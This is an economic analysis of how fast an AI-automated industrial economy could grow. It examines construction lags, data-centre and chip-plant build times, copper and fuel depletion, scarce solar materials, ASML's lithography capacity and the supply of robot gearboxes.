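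A six-month lag does not mean a six-month construction project. Builders use materials gradually, so the foundations wait for the whole job and the last machines hardly wait at all. The average lag is about half the construction time. Binder's six months therefore correspond to buildings that take a year, which is ordinary today, and he thinks robot crews could finish them in three to six months. (The rule of one-half breaks down when growth is very fast. If industry doubled every month, a six-month project would be as costly as a lag of nearly four months, because the materials committed first would have had so long to multiply.)

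Binder later gave each industry its own construction and delivery times, based on the fastest anyone has demonstrated. These reduce growth from 1.15 to 0.88 a year in the version of the economy without offices and services for employees. According to the formula, a single lag of between three and four months would have the same effect. Removing every delay would raise this economy's growth rate by about 30 percent, as much as free energy does in Binder's model.

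Delays would matter more with better power plants. An economy running on the lightweight solar power system could double in about six months without delays, or about eight months with the same delay as before.

### A power system that doubles in weeks

Turning raw materials into Binder's solar power system takes little time. He estimates that the average unit of energy is used 2.4 days before the system starts to generate, if all the factories stand next to each other and robots do the work. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, but those metals account for only 4 percent of the energy. About two-thirds of the energy is used a day or two before generation starts, when the main delay is waiting for sunrise on a new field. With a = 35, a lag of 2.4 days lowers the growth rate to 29 a year.

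The factories take longer to build. Binder had the AI model Claude estimate the construction time for each, which came to two to three weeks for most and up to five weeks for the hottest, such as aluminium smelters. Including the factories raises the doubling time to the 16 days reported earlier. Transport adds more time, since the materials make two or three journeys between the mine and the finished field. Binder allows up to twelve days for each journey, including loading and storage, and still finds doubling times between ten days and a month for every version of the system he considers.

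These results depend heavily on the factories going up in weeks. The growth equation from the discussion of the solar design can include a longer construction time D:

1 = gA × e^(2.4g) + g²B × (e^(gD) − 1)/(gD)

Here g is growth per day, A is the 10.4 days the system takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it, and B, which is 154 days², represents its factories. The last factor uses Binder's assumption that builders use energy evenly throughout construction. If D is a little over three weeks, the equation reproduces his figure of 16 days.

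| Time to build each factory | Doubling time of the solar system (days) |
|---|---|
| About three weeks | 16 |
| 168 days | 32 |
| One year | 51 |
| Two years | 81 |

If factories took two years to build, the system would therefore double in 81 days, the same as if everything in it took ten times as much energy to make. That is still faster than today's solar plants could double, but energy would no longer be the main limit.

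### How fast people have built

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took 168 days to build, which Binder treats as current best practice. Most factories take one to two years. Even in Shanghai, Tesla took nearly a year to go from breaking ground in January 2019 to delivering the first cars at the end of December.

Wartime shipyards cut construction times by building the same design repeatedly. The first American Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took 244 days to build in 1941. Within two years the average was about six weeks. One yard assembled a ship in less than five days, not counting the time spent making large sections of the hull in advance.

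The best-known record for building an AI data centre has a similar problem. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) says that in 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, a cluster of AI chips in Memphis, "from scratch in 122 days". But xAI put it in a former Electrolux factory (BOND, *Trends in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), so the walls and roof were already there. Even so, 122 days was much faster than the 24 months xAI says it had been told to expect.

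Its successor, Colossus 2, reached 200 megawatts in six months, while similar projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Reaching a gigawatt takes longer. The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest American sites by satellite, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction, based partly on companies' plans.

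Putting up a data centre's building is often quicker than equipping it. Epoch AI assumes that wiring, cooling, computers and network connections take another 150 days after the roof is finished. At a New Jersey project for the cloud company Nebius, the developer, DataOne, planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months, using prefabricated parts. The shell went up remarkably fast, but suppliers delivered late and the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer to install. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the job took 10 to 11 months, which they still consider very fast.

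The average lag can be short even when construction is slow, because the most expensive equipment may arrive last. By Binder's figures, servers make up about two-thirds of the cost of a data centre. If construction takes 15 months, and the servers wait one month while everything else waits half the construction time, the average lag is a little over three months. A late cooling system or power connection adds more to the average lag than a late foundation, because nearly all the capital is already in place and sits idle during the delay.

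Chip plants take longer to build than data centres. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC built its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, in about 20 months with crews working around the clock, then needed most of another year to begin mass production. Some of that extra time goes into learning to make chips with few defects, which faster construction would not speed up.

Construction times vary most for power stations. In Egypt, Siemens and its partners finished three gas-fired plants with a total capacity of 14.4 gigawatts in 27.5 months, a record for that kind of plant. The fastest-built large nuclear reactors, in Japan in the 1990s, took around four years. A reactor generates nothing until nearly all of it is complete, whereas a solar farm can connect its first rows of panels while crews are still installing the rest.

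### What physics requires

Very little of these construction times is physically necessary, but some steps have a minimum. Precast concrete cures for about two weeks in Binder's model. A new furnace needs one to two weeks of gradual heating or its lining will crack. Refiners could deposit copper faster by using more current, but the metal would grow in spikes. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in the factory, although Binder assumes AI could cut this by two-thirds.

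Most of these minimums are days or weeks, and builders can avoid some of them. In 2025 Meta installed AI chips in heavy-duty tents while the permanent buildings were still going up, according to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a satellite review of 138 American projects. One of Meta's tent sites came online faster than any other project in the review. But Meta's 11 projects took longer on average than the industry's, so Meta evidently did not use tents for all of them.

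Working hours matter more. American construction crews work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Suppose a one-year project includes a month of curing, heating and testing that can't be sped up. Working around the clock could at best cut the other 11 months to about two and a half, and the whole project to between three and four months. This is near the fast end of what Binder expects of robots, and it requires no new construction technology. But parts would have to arrive four times as fast, and parts deliveries were where the New Jersey project first fell behind.

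A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers may wait years for one because manufacturers' order books are full. Binder counts only the three months, which is correct for steady growth because a transformer that nobody has started making ties up no copper or steel. But a long queue does mean that transformer makers are growing more slowly than their customers, and the customers can't fix that by all ordering earlier. Gas turbines and grid connections have similar queues.

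Permits that come before construction resemble queues. An industry that knew it would need 100 sites in three years could apply for all of them now, so a three-year wait would postpone the first doubling without necessarily slowing later ones. Permits delay more when one part's permit holds up the rest. A data-centre campus for Oracle in New Mexico depends on a new gas pipeline, but the state refused to let the pipeline cross public land, and federal regulators ordered a full review of alternative routes. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus to get its first power in 2029, although Oracle had told investors it would deliver in the first half of 2027. Binder's fastest cases assume that regulation takes no time, which is a political assumption and the least certain part of his construction estimates.

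### Building everything at once

Builders who set speed records get the best crews and the first deliveries. An economy that doubled every year would have to build nearly everything quickly, and its projects could not all get that priority.

The data-centre boom is a partial test of how fast construction can double. Spending on American data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, up 94 percent from a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion*). At that pace it doubles in about 13 months, although some of the increase may be higher prices. The figures leave out servers and racks (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*).

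So far, building more has not slowed individual projects. SynMax found that the median project due in 2025 took five months less than its older data would have predicted, and that large sites were built at least as fast as small ones. It credits standard modular designs, closer control of suppliers and temporary structures. The company sells construction forecasts, and its median covers only projects that broke ground, which excludes some of the most extreme delays. The findings also cover 2025, before most of the latest jump in spending.

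Reports of widespread delays are harder to interpret. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) covered a forecast that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late. Up to 11 gigawatts of planned capacity showed no sign of construction, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that most of those projects were never realistic. Some had no customer, no financing and no equipment on order, and a newcomer may need more than four years from buying land to opening. Their own forecast for the sites the largest technology companies build for themselves changed by about 1 percent in six months. They sell a competing forecast, but SynMax's count supports them. Companies had announced nearly 600 projects for 2026, and SynMax expected about 200 to open.

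SynMax's satellite images suggest that about 40 percent of AI data-centre sites under construction may also be delayed, some by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The article mentions shortages of labour and materials, and the companies deny that they are behind. Construction can get faster while more projects miss their deadlines if developers now promise dates that only a record-fast build could meet.

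The boom is also a limited test because data centres account for only about 5 percent of American construction spending, and their developers can outbid other builders for electricians, cranes and switchgear. Wartime shipbuilders had a similar advantage when they completed about three Liberty ships a day at their peak in 1943, because the government had stopped civilian car production and was rationing steel. An economy in which construction has to grow from 5 to 20 percent of output, as in Binder's model, cannot take all the extra crews and equipment from elsewhere in the economy.

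Automated industry would have to make its own construction equipment and crews, which is possible once robots do the work. In steady growth, the factories that make cranes and switchgear double along with everything else, and a robot crew that has built one standard factory can pass on all it learned to the next thousand crews. Shortages of builders are therefore most likely in the first few years, while the economy is still changing its mix of industries. Specialised plants that nobody has built many times would probably remain slower to build.

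With today's production methods, doubling would not slow very much if the records failed to hold. In Binder's model, six-month construction projects give a doubling time of almost exactly one year, two-year projects give 1.2 years, and four-year projects give 1.4 years. These figures assume equipment lags of about five weeks and do not allow for costlier mining.

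## Could ores and refined materials run short first?

Mines take longer to open than factories or power stations. In *From Discovery to Delay*, a study for S&P Global, Manalo (2026) reports that mines discovered and opened since 1990 took 14 years on average. An industry that doubled every year would grow 16,000-fold in that time.

Even if new mines open quickly, industry could run short of a material because the ground holds too little of it, or because the remaining ore is so poor that extracting it takes too much energy and machinery.

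### How much copper is left

Mining companies report reserves, the metal they could extract profitably today. Companies explore only as far ahead as their business requires, so the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) calls reserves a "working inventory". World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since produced about 712 million tonnes, yet reserves have risen to 980 million. Resource estimates are broader because they include poorer deposits and some that nobody has found yet. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) gives 1.5 billion tonnes in identified deposits and an estimated 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones.

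In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling everything people have built would then take another 800 million tonnes, or 35 years of mining at the current rate of 23 million tonnes a year. An economy five times as large would need 3.2 billion tonnes more, about two-thirds of the world's copper resources. One ten times as large would need 7.2 billion tonnes more, which exceeds what geologists think exists in usable deposits.

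Industry could grow for longer than this suggests, because it would not have to copy everything. In the United States, 42 percent of copper goes into buildings and 10 percent into consumer goods, while industrial machinery takes only 7 percent.

### Why poorer ore takes more energy

Copper ore now contains about 0.5 percent copper on average, compared with 2 percent in 1900. At 0.25 percent, miners would have to process 400 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal instead of 200, with about twice the energy and twice as many trucks and crushers:

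mining capital per tonne of metal = today's capital per tonne × today's grade / new grade

Smelting is different because mills first turn ore of any grade into a concentrate of about 30 percent copper. Binder combines the rule for mining with data on how much copper the world's deposits hold at each grade. The grades below are for the poorest ore miners would have to use.

| Size of economy | Extra copper needed (million tonnes) | Ore grade (%) | Rock per tonne of copper (tonnes) | Mining capital per tonne, relative to today |
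|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 0.5 | 200 | 1 |
| 2 times | 800 | 0.37 | 270 | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 3,200 | 0.25 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 7,200 | 0.15 | 670 | 3.3 |

The last row is probably too optimistic, since Binder's grade for it assumes total extraction of only a little over 5 billion tonnes. Poor ores also tend to contain smaller mineral grains, so mills must grind them more finely. If mining capital rose with the 1.5th power of the grade ratio, the tenfold economy would need six times as much mining capital per tonne. Lower grades matter less when smelting is counted too. Binder cites a comparison of 34 metals, which implies that halving the grade raises the energy for the whole process by only about 50%.

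The record fits the simple rule loosely. Average copper grades have fallen by 40 percent since 1991, according to mining.com's *Acid test* (2026), so by the rule each tonne of copper should now take two-thirds more energy to mine. Arndt and Philibert (2025) argue that better technology has let miners use poorer ores without major increases in energy use. But the capital needed to expand existing copper mines has risen by 65 percent since 2020, far too quickly for falling grades to be the main reason. Other metals are harder to judge. *The energy transition paradox* (2026) notes that forecasts disagree and only six metals appear in more than two studies.

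### Metal locked in ordinary rock

Ore grades cannot keep falling gradually forever. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals such as copper, tin and gold form separate mineral grains in ore, which mills can free by crushing the rock. In ordinary rock, single atoms of the metal sit inside the crystals of common minerals. Extracting them means breaking down the whole rock chemically, which would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

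For copper, the boundary is probably around 0.1 percent. The Earth's crust averages much less, 63 parts per million (0.0063 percent), according to USGS's *Tin Statistics and Information*. Conventional mills can't process ore much below 0.2 percent, so the tenfold economy would need new methods before it reached the boundary.

Iron and aluminium have no such boundary because they are common. Aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the crust, and it can replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium wire needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Aluminium takes about twice as much energy per kilogram to produce as copper, so the two wires take about the same energy. As copper ores get poorer, aluminium wire will take less energy than copper wire. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 30 percent larger, which most factories could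 accept.

Gold and silver are harder to replace. A reader of Binder's series calculated that extracting today's output of both from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, and noted that electronics need gold. The calculation is plausible, since ordinary rock contains about 4 parts per billion of gold and a year's supply would require processing some 800 billion tonnes of it. But electronics use only a few hundred tonnes of gold a year, and people already own more than 200,000 tonnes, mostly as jewellery and bars. Silver is a bigger problem, because industry uses more than half of the supply and existing stocks are smaller relative to its needs. Manufacturers would have to replace much of the silver with copper, as some makers of solar cells have begun to do.

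### Metals slow growth less than oil does

Binder expects mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings, and mines for iron and most other ores to need about 1.5 times as much. He estimates that this would lower the economy's maximum growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 per year, adding eight days to the doubling time of about ten and a half months.

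The effect is small because mining makes up only about 4 percent of what goes into new capital, and a fast-growing economy uses far more steel than copper. Even if copper and the three similar metals needed 20 times as much mining capital, growth would fall only to 0.75. This test assumes mines can expand as fast as everything else.

Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and current technology could recover about 1.5 trillion more. Binder estimates that a third of past production, roughly 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist now. Doubling these twice would take three times as much oil, leaving none for vehicles or heating.

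The one-third estimate is rough and rests on investment's share of GDP and an allowance for the higher energy use of industries that make capital goods. Another reader objected that factories already make oil from coal and gas, and Binder replied that the limit applies to today's production methods. Gas would last longer, since people have used only 16 percent of it, but growing the economy tenfold would take 675 of the remaining 790 trillion cubic metres. Coal would not run out at any economy size Binder considers, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

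Growth would slow before oil and gas ran out, because extracting them would take more capital. If they took five times as much capital to extract, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58, and if they took ten times as much, it would fall to 0.41. Once they needed roughly seven to nine times as much capital as today, industry would grow faster by switching to nuclear power (0.50 in the same model) or solar power with batteries (0.45).

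### Scarce elements in solar film

Binder's lightweight solar design would replace fossil fuels, but it contains elements that industry hardly uses now. Its light-capturing perovskite includes caesium and iodine. The table compares the amounts his design needs with reserves and current mining. The caesium figures come from Tuck's *Cesium* (2026), the iodine figures from Schnebele's *Iodine* (2026), and the tin figures from USGS (2026).

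| Element | Needed for 18 terawatts (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Years of current mining for 18 terawatts | Capacity that would use up reserves (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | under 0.19 | no reliable output data | about 60 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | over 6.3 | 47 | about 70 |
| Tin | 0.22 | over 6 | 0.8 | about 480 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 980 | 0.7 | about 1,100 |

Binder rounds these limits to about 100 terawatts for caesium and iodine and about 1,000 terawatts for tin. A power system that doubled every 13 days would grow from 18 terawatts, which is what the world uses now, to 100 in about a month. Even without growth, replacing 18 terawatts of the one-year panels every year would use up the iodine reserves in four years unless the industry recycled the panels.

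The oceans contain about 90 billion tonnes of iodine, at a concentration of 0.06 parts per million. Binder's design needs 0.09 g of iodine per watt, which is the amount in 1.5 tonnes of seawater. Lifting that much water by ten metres takes 0.15 MJ, which one watt of capacity generates in 1.7 days. If a plant could capture all the iodine using no energy beyond the lifting, the system's payback time would rise from 10.4 to about 12 days. If the whole process took ten times the lifting energy, the payback time would rise to 27 days. Some seaweeds accumulate iodine to as much as 0.45 percent of their dry weight, and seaweed was a major commercial source until 1959.

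The design needs very little caesium. *Global pegmatite-hosted lithium, cesium, and rubidium resources* finds that caesium deposits fall into two groups, with typical grades of 2.4 and 0.035 percent caesium oxide. Even at the lower grade, a watt of capacity would require only about 9 g of rock for its caesium, compared with 180 g for its copper. Energy would hardly matter, but nobody knows whether enough such deposits exist. Rubidium can often replace caesium, but it comes from similar deposits and is no easier to obtain. Binder thinks engineers could probably design the film without caesium.

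### Why mines take so long to open

Copper mines take 17.5 years on average from discovery to production, according to S&P Global (2026). Companies spend most of that time on work other than construction. *The Long Road To Copper*, from International Copper Association Australia, describes a study of 268 mines in which discovery, exploration and feasibility studies took almost 12 years. The full time from discovery to production ranged from about 10 years in Laos to 34 in Zambia, which suggests that geology and construction do not require several decades.

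Manalo mainly blames permits for recent delays. Twenty-nine mines that have yet to open are expected to take nearly 30 years on average from discovery to opening, five times as long as mines that opened in the 1990s. That comparison exaggerates the change because the study covers only mines discovered since 1990. Any that opened in the 1990s must have taken less than ten years, while the unopened mines include projects that have been stuck for decades.

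Individual cases are better evidence for the point about permits. The planned Resolution copper mine in Arizona, beneath land that Native American tribes consider sacred, may not open until the mid-2030s, about 40 years after the deposit was discovered. In March 2026 a court allowed the transfer of the land, but the project still needs state permits for water, air and waste. Ecuador's government revoked the environmental licence for the Loma Larga gold mine four months after granting it, because local people feared for their water.

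Automated industry could explore many sites at once and start with deposits that geologists already know. Neither would persuade a government that did not want the mine to license it. Applying early could keep other permits from slowing steady growth, but it would help less with mines, because an industry that doubled every year could hardly plan 17 years ahead. It would also have to find new deposits at a rate that doubled every year, and exploration is already getting harder. The average drilling depth for copper has increased by nearly half since 2010, to about 600 metres.

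Forecasts show copper running short even with much slower growth. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* projects that demand will rise by 50 percent by 2040 and could exceed supply by 10 million tonnes. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects existing and planned mines to fall about 25 percent short of what the world needs in 2035. For the world's copper stock to double in one year, mines would have to produce about 550 million tonnes, 24 times their current annual output. Leaving out the copper in buildings and consumer goods would roughly halve that amount.

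Output of some materials can grow faster. Lithium production rose from 222,000 to 290,000 tonnes in 2025, according to USGS (2026), a pace that would double it in 2.6 years. Smelters are also easier to add than mines. China has built so many copper smelters that there was too little ore to supply them all, and the benchmark fee for processing concentrate fell to zero in 2026 as a result.

### When more energy would help

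With enough energy and equipment, industry could crush poorer ore, replace copper with aluminium and extract iodine from the sea. It could also get more dysprosium, a rare-earth metal that helps magnets work at high temperatures. Binder estimates that an industry short of dysprosium could process 50 to 100 tonnes of mixed rare earths for each tonne it needs, and store or discard the rest. In these cases a shortage of materials is largely a shortage of energy, and it would lengthen the energy payback time.

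More energy would do less to increase the supply of by-product metals. Producers recover gallium mainly from aluminium and zinc ores, germanium from zinc and coal, and tellurium from copper and lead, so a higher price does little to increase supply. If every industry doubled together, these by-products could double too. A shortage would arise if, for example, chipmakers' demand for gallium grew faster than aluminium production. Refineries would then need more equipment to recover gallium from the ore they already process, or chipmakers would need a substitute.

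Energy also can't quickly replace a supplier that stops exporting. China refines over 90 percent of the world's gallium, graphite, manganese and rare earths. In 2026 copper producers ran short of sulphuric acid, which they use to extract more than 15 percent of the world's newly mined copper. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz had blocked about half of the seaborne trade in sulphur, and China had banned acid exports. *Acid test* reports that some producers had only 30 to 60 days of sulphur or acid left.

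## Are chips, precision machines and know-how harder to multiply than power?

A factory's drawings and parts list leave out much of what makes it work. A plant for advanced chips follows a recipe of roughly a thousand steps, each with its own temperature, timing and gases, and an error in one step can ruin all the others. Its engineers also have tacit knowledge, meaning skill they can't fully write down, such as recognising from a pattern of faults which machine has drifted out of tolerance. The plant's suppliers, and their suppliers in turn, have skills of their own.

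Binder assumes that new factories have all this from the day they open. That is reasonable for a warehouse or a solar farm, but not for a chip plant.

### How practice raises yield

Chipmakers measure much of their know-how by yield, the share of chips that work. In the simplest model, defects land at random on the silicon wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre, and a chip of area A works only if none lands on it:

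yield = e^(−AD)

With one defect per square centimetre, 37 percent of 1 cm² chips work. With a tenth as many defects, 90 percent do. The largest AI processors measure about 8 cm², and the same improvement raises their yield from 0.03 percent to 45 percent. A new plant can therefore make small chips successfully while almost none of its large ones work.

Engineers reduce defects by processing wafers, finding out what went wrong, adjusting the recipe and trying again. If, for illustration, each 90-day round removed a fifth of the defects, cutting them tenfold would take ten rounds, or two and a half years. An AI that removed two-fifths per round would need a little over a year. If it also shortened each round to 30 days, it would need four to five months. Real plants learn faster than one round at a time because they start new wafers every day and test many steps separately. Even so, better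 analysis only reduces the number of trials, and each trial still takes time.

TSMC's next manufacturing process, A14, is at this stage. According to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), a test memory circuit had reached a yield of almost 90 percent by July 2026. But the company does not plan to start trial production until 2027, or volume production until 2028.

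### What AI could supply at once

AI could quickly take over the part of know-how that is information. It could compare records from every machine in every plant, copy the best settings between sites and spot faults that people miss. Forethought suggests that workers could wear cameras and microphones and get advice on each task as they do it. Its researchers think AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over. By their estimate, more productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again.

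The last factor is extra labour, so know-how accounts for a factor of six at most. Even that is probably far too high for chips, because the estimate relies on the gap between average firms and the best ones. TSMC is already the best at what it does, so AI would have no better firm to copy.

Inventing a new process takes longer than copying an old one because nobody knows the right settings yet. Forethought expects some technologies to speed up only after industry has begun to expand, since researchers will need more physical equipment for their experiments. An automated industry that kept making today's chips could skip this work and just build more plants.

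Copying a chip plant is also hard. TSMC starts each new process in Taiwan because production has to stay close to its research engineers, according to its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It expects its new foreign plants to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. The lower margin is weak evidence that skill is hard to copy, because construction also costs more abroad.

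### From an empty site to full output

The stages in the table overlap, so their times do not simply add up.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high volume | 5–7 years | TSMC, for A14 |
| Build a plant | 2–3 years | TSMC, general estimate |
| Build a large plant in Taiwan | about 19 months | An engineering firm's recent project |
| Get from a finished building to volume production | at least 14 months | TSMC, second Arizona plant |
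| Raise a new plant to full output | 1–2 years | TSMC, general estimate |

The 19-month figure comes from an executive at Exyte, a company that designs and builds chip plants. He said that the same job takes twice as long and costs twice as much in the United States, according to TrendForce's *Building a Fab in the U.S. Reportedly Costs Double* (2025).

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave the estimates of two to three years and one to two years when analysts asked about competitors, including a chip plant that Elon Musk plans to build. Wei had an obvious reason to make the business sound difficult, but TSMC's schedule in Arizona fits his estimates, as does its Kumamoto plant, which took nearly three years.

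Building and filling a plant therefore takes three to five years, even with a proven process. An industry that doubled every year would grow 8- to 32-fold in that time.

TSMC can expand without new buildings. It is converting machines from its 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one and getting more wafers out of existing plants. (The numbers are names for generations of chips and no longer describe the size of anything on them.) These measures add capacity quickly, but only up to a point.

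### One maker of lithography machines

The most advanced chips depend on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. ASML's management expected to ship about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, over 50 percent more than the year before. In its July results, ASML (2026) said it planned to raise capacity by 30 percent for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. If both increases went ahead, that would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

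Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026) reports that ASML's planned supply will not fully meet demand in either year. The company is considering a larger expansion for 2028, and some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. One investment bank thinks TSMC could get 38 machines in 2027 but would like about 45, according to Lapedus in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*.

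Growth in the number of machines in use matters more than growth in ASML's sales. Suppose chipmakers had about 300 EUV machines at the end of 2025, a rough figure. The 260 that ASML plans to add over three years would nearly double the fleet by the end of 2028, and upgrades to older machines could raise output enough to make up the difference. Doubling the fleet every year would instead require 300 new machines in 2026 and 600 in 2027.

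ASML could probably grow faster than 30 percent a year, since it has just grown by more than 50. It is cautious partly because it has to hire people and order parts long before delivery, and Nordqvist notes that customers may change their plans in the meantime. Wei has the same worry about his own customers. He believes each one's forecast, but not the total. If the economy were certain to keep doubling, this worry would disappear, but expansion would still be technically difficult because ASML's suppliers would have to expand too. The German company Zeiss, for example, is the only maker of the mirrors that focus the light.

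Growth rates vary widely across the rest of the chip industry. World capacity for chips on 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size for modern plants, should rise by about 8 percent a year from 2027 to 2029, according to SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook*. At that pace it would double in nine years. TSMC's capacity for its newest chips, the 2-nanometre generation, is due to grow by 70 percent a year through 2028, doubling every 16 months, according to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*. That growth starts from a small base, since these chips brought in only 3 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But TSMC's expansion shows that a company can bring several plants into production at once with a process it has barely finished developing.

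### Is chip production too small to matter?

A reader commented on Binder's first post that doubling the production of advanced chips could plausibly be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital, and that doubling chip production every year might be hard with current technology. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by having more chip production. The reader still doubted that more money would be enough, because chipmaking is very complex and slow to expand, but thought the problem might come only with the fourth doubling instead of the first.

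Binder's reply can be tested with his own figures. His economy takes 0.87 years to reproduce itself if nothing is delayed, and computing accounts for about 0.03 years of that. A delay L before computing equipment starts work multiplies computing's part by e^(gL), as in the earlier formula for construction delays:

1/g = 0.84 + 0.028 × c × e^(gL)

Here c is the amount of computing equipment the economy needs, relative to Binder's central estimate. The formula is approximate. It overstates the effect of slow chip plants because it applies the delay to everything in a data centre.

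| Delay before computing equipment starts work | Doubling time, Binder's estimate (months) | 3 times as much computing (months) | 10 times as much (months) | 100 times as much (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 | 9 | 30 |
| 2 years | 9 | 10 | 14 | 42 |
| 4 years | 11 | 14 | 20 | 51 |

At Binder's central estimate, a four-year delay lengthens the doubling time from seven months to eleven. So he is right that a small industry with long lead times doesn't have to stop the rest from growing fast, but that conclusion depends on his very uncertain estimate of the computing needed to replace a worker. If replacing a worker took 100 times as much computing, the economy would take two and a half years to double even without the delay.

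Chipmakers already make up for slow projects by running many at once. TSMC began volume production of its 3-nanometre chips in late 2022 and its 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, and its A14 chips are due in 2028. A new generation arrives every three years, although each takes five to seven years. Companies worldwide planned to open 97 large chip plants between 2023 and 2025, according to SEMI.

However, the table describes an economy that has already been growing steadily for years. With a four-year delay and a doubling time of eleven months, it would have about 18 units of computing capacity under construction for each one in operation. Today's industry has far less under construction. If owners ordered the extra plants tomorrow, they would get almost no chips from them for three years, whatever they paid, because each building needs a roof before machines can be installed, and the machines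 must arrive before workers can practise on them.

Memory chips show that high profits do little to expand production in the short run. Another reader of Binder's post suggested them as an example of such a shortage. Demand from AI has raised prices so much that one memory maker has a gross margin of 86 percent, by Wei's account. Competitors would quickly enter the market for profits like that if they could build plants in a few months.

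Binder and his critic were partly answering different questions. Binder explicitly asked how fast an economy could grow with current technology if it were already organised for growth. The critic's worry is much stronger for the first several years of expansion. The suggestion that chips would become scarce only at the fourth doubling is also reasonable, because while automated industry was still small, it could outbid other buyers for chips from existing plants.

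### Could older chips do the job?

A third reader pointed out that EUV machines may be hard to multiply but that older kinds of chip are much easier. TSMC first made 7-nanometre chips, three generations behind its newest, without EUV light. It mainly used immersion machines, which print with ordinary ultraviolet light through a film of water. ASML can make about 130 immersion machines in 2026, twice as many as its EUV machines, and plans to expand at the same rate. Advanced plants also need immersion machines for many layers of their chips, so not all of the machines would be available for older designs.

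Older chips use more electricity and silicon for the same work. TSMC says its A14 chips will use 25 to 30 percent less power than its 2-nanometre chips at the same speed. If each of the previous three generations saved about as much, a 7-nanometre chip would need 2.4 to 2.9 times as much electricity as a 2-nanometre one. Data centres could afford this, because electricity costs less than 4 percent of their revenue in Binder's model. But using older chips to relieve part of the chip shortage would increase demand for power plants.

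Suppose older chips required three times as much computing equipment but had a delay of two years instead of four. According to the table, the economy would double in about ten months, slightly faster than with advanced chips. Older chips could therefore replace advanced ones without slowing steady growth much, as long as AI does not need far more computing than Binder assumes.

Some older chipmaking capacity may even be unused. TSMC says demand for older chips is not that strong, apart from a few products such as image sensors and power-management chips. Lapedus cites a forecast that TSMC will convert part of a 28-nanometre plant to 3-nanometre production, which suggests that buyers value newer chips much more highly.

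Switching to older processors would also leave other shortages in place. AI systems need fast memory, which manufacturers have to connect to the processor in a single package. TSMC's packaging lines are so full that they limit its customers' growth, and Wei said he would welcome a competitor taking some of the work.

### Gearboxes, screws and magnets

Robots also contain precision parts, but factories can make most of these without the cleanliness or accuracy of a chip plant. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. It then compares the parts in one robot with the world's output of each part. The table shows how many humanoids a year that output could supply if robot makers got all of it.

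| Part | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary gearboxes | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal gearboxes | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave gearboxes | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution position sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Gearboxes would run out first. A motor spins fast but with little force, so a robot's joints need gearboxes to trade speed for force. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 gearboxes. World gearbox output could equip about 30 times as many humanoids as manufacturers made in 2025. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, as it has recently, it would reach that limit in two and a half years.

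The limit would be lower for robots with skilful hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such hands could at least triple the number of gearboxes per robot. Fingers also need smaller gearboxes than suppliers mostly make today. But better software has often let robots do precise work with simple grippers, which may be enough for warehouses.

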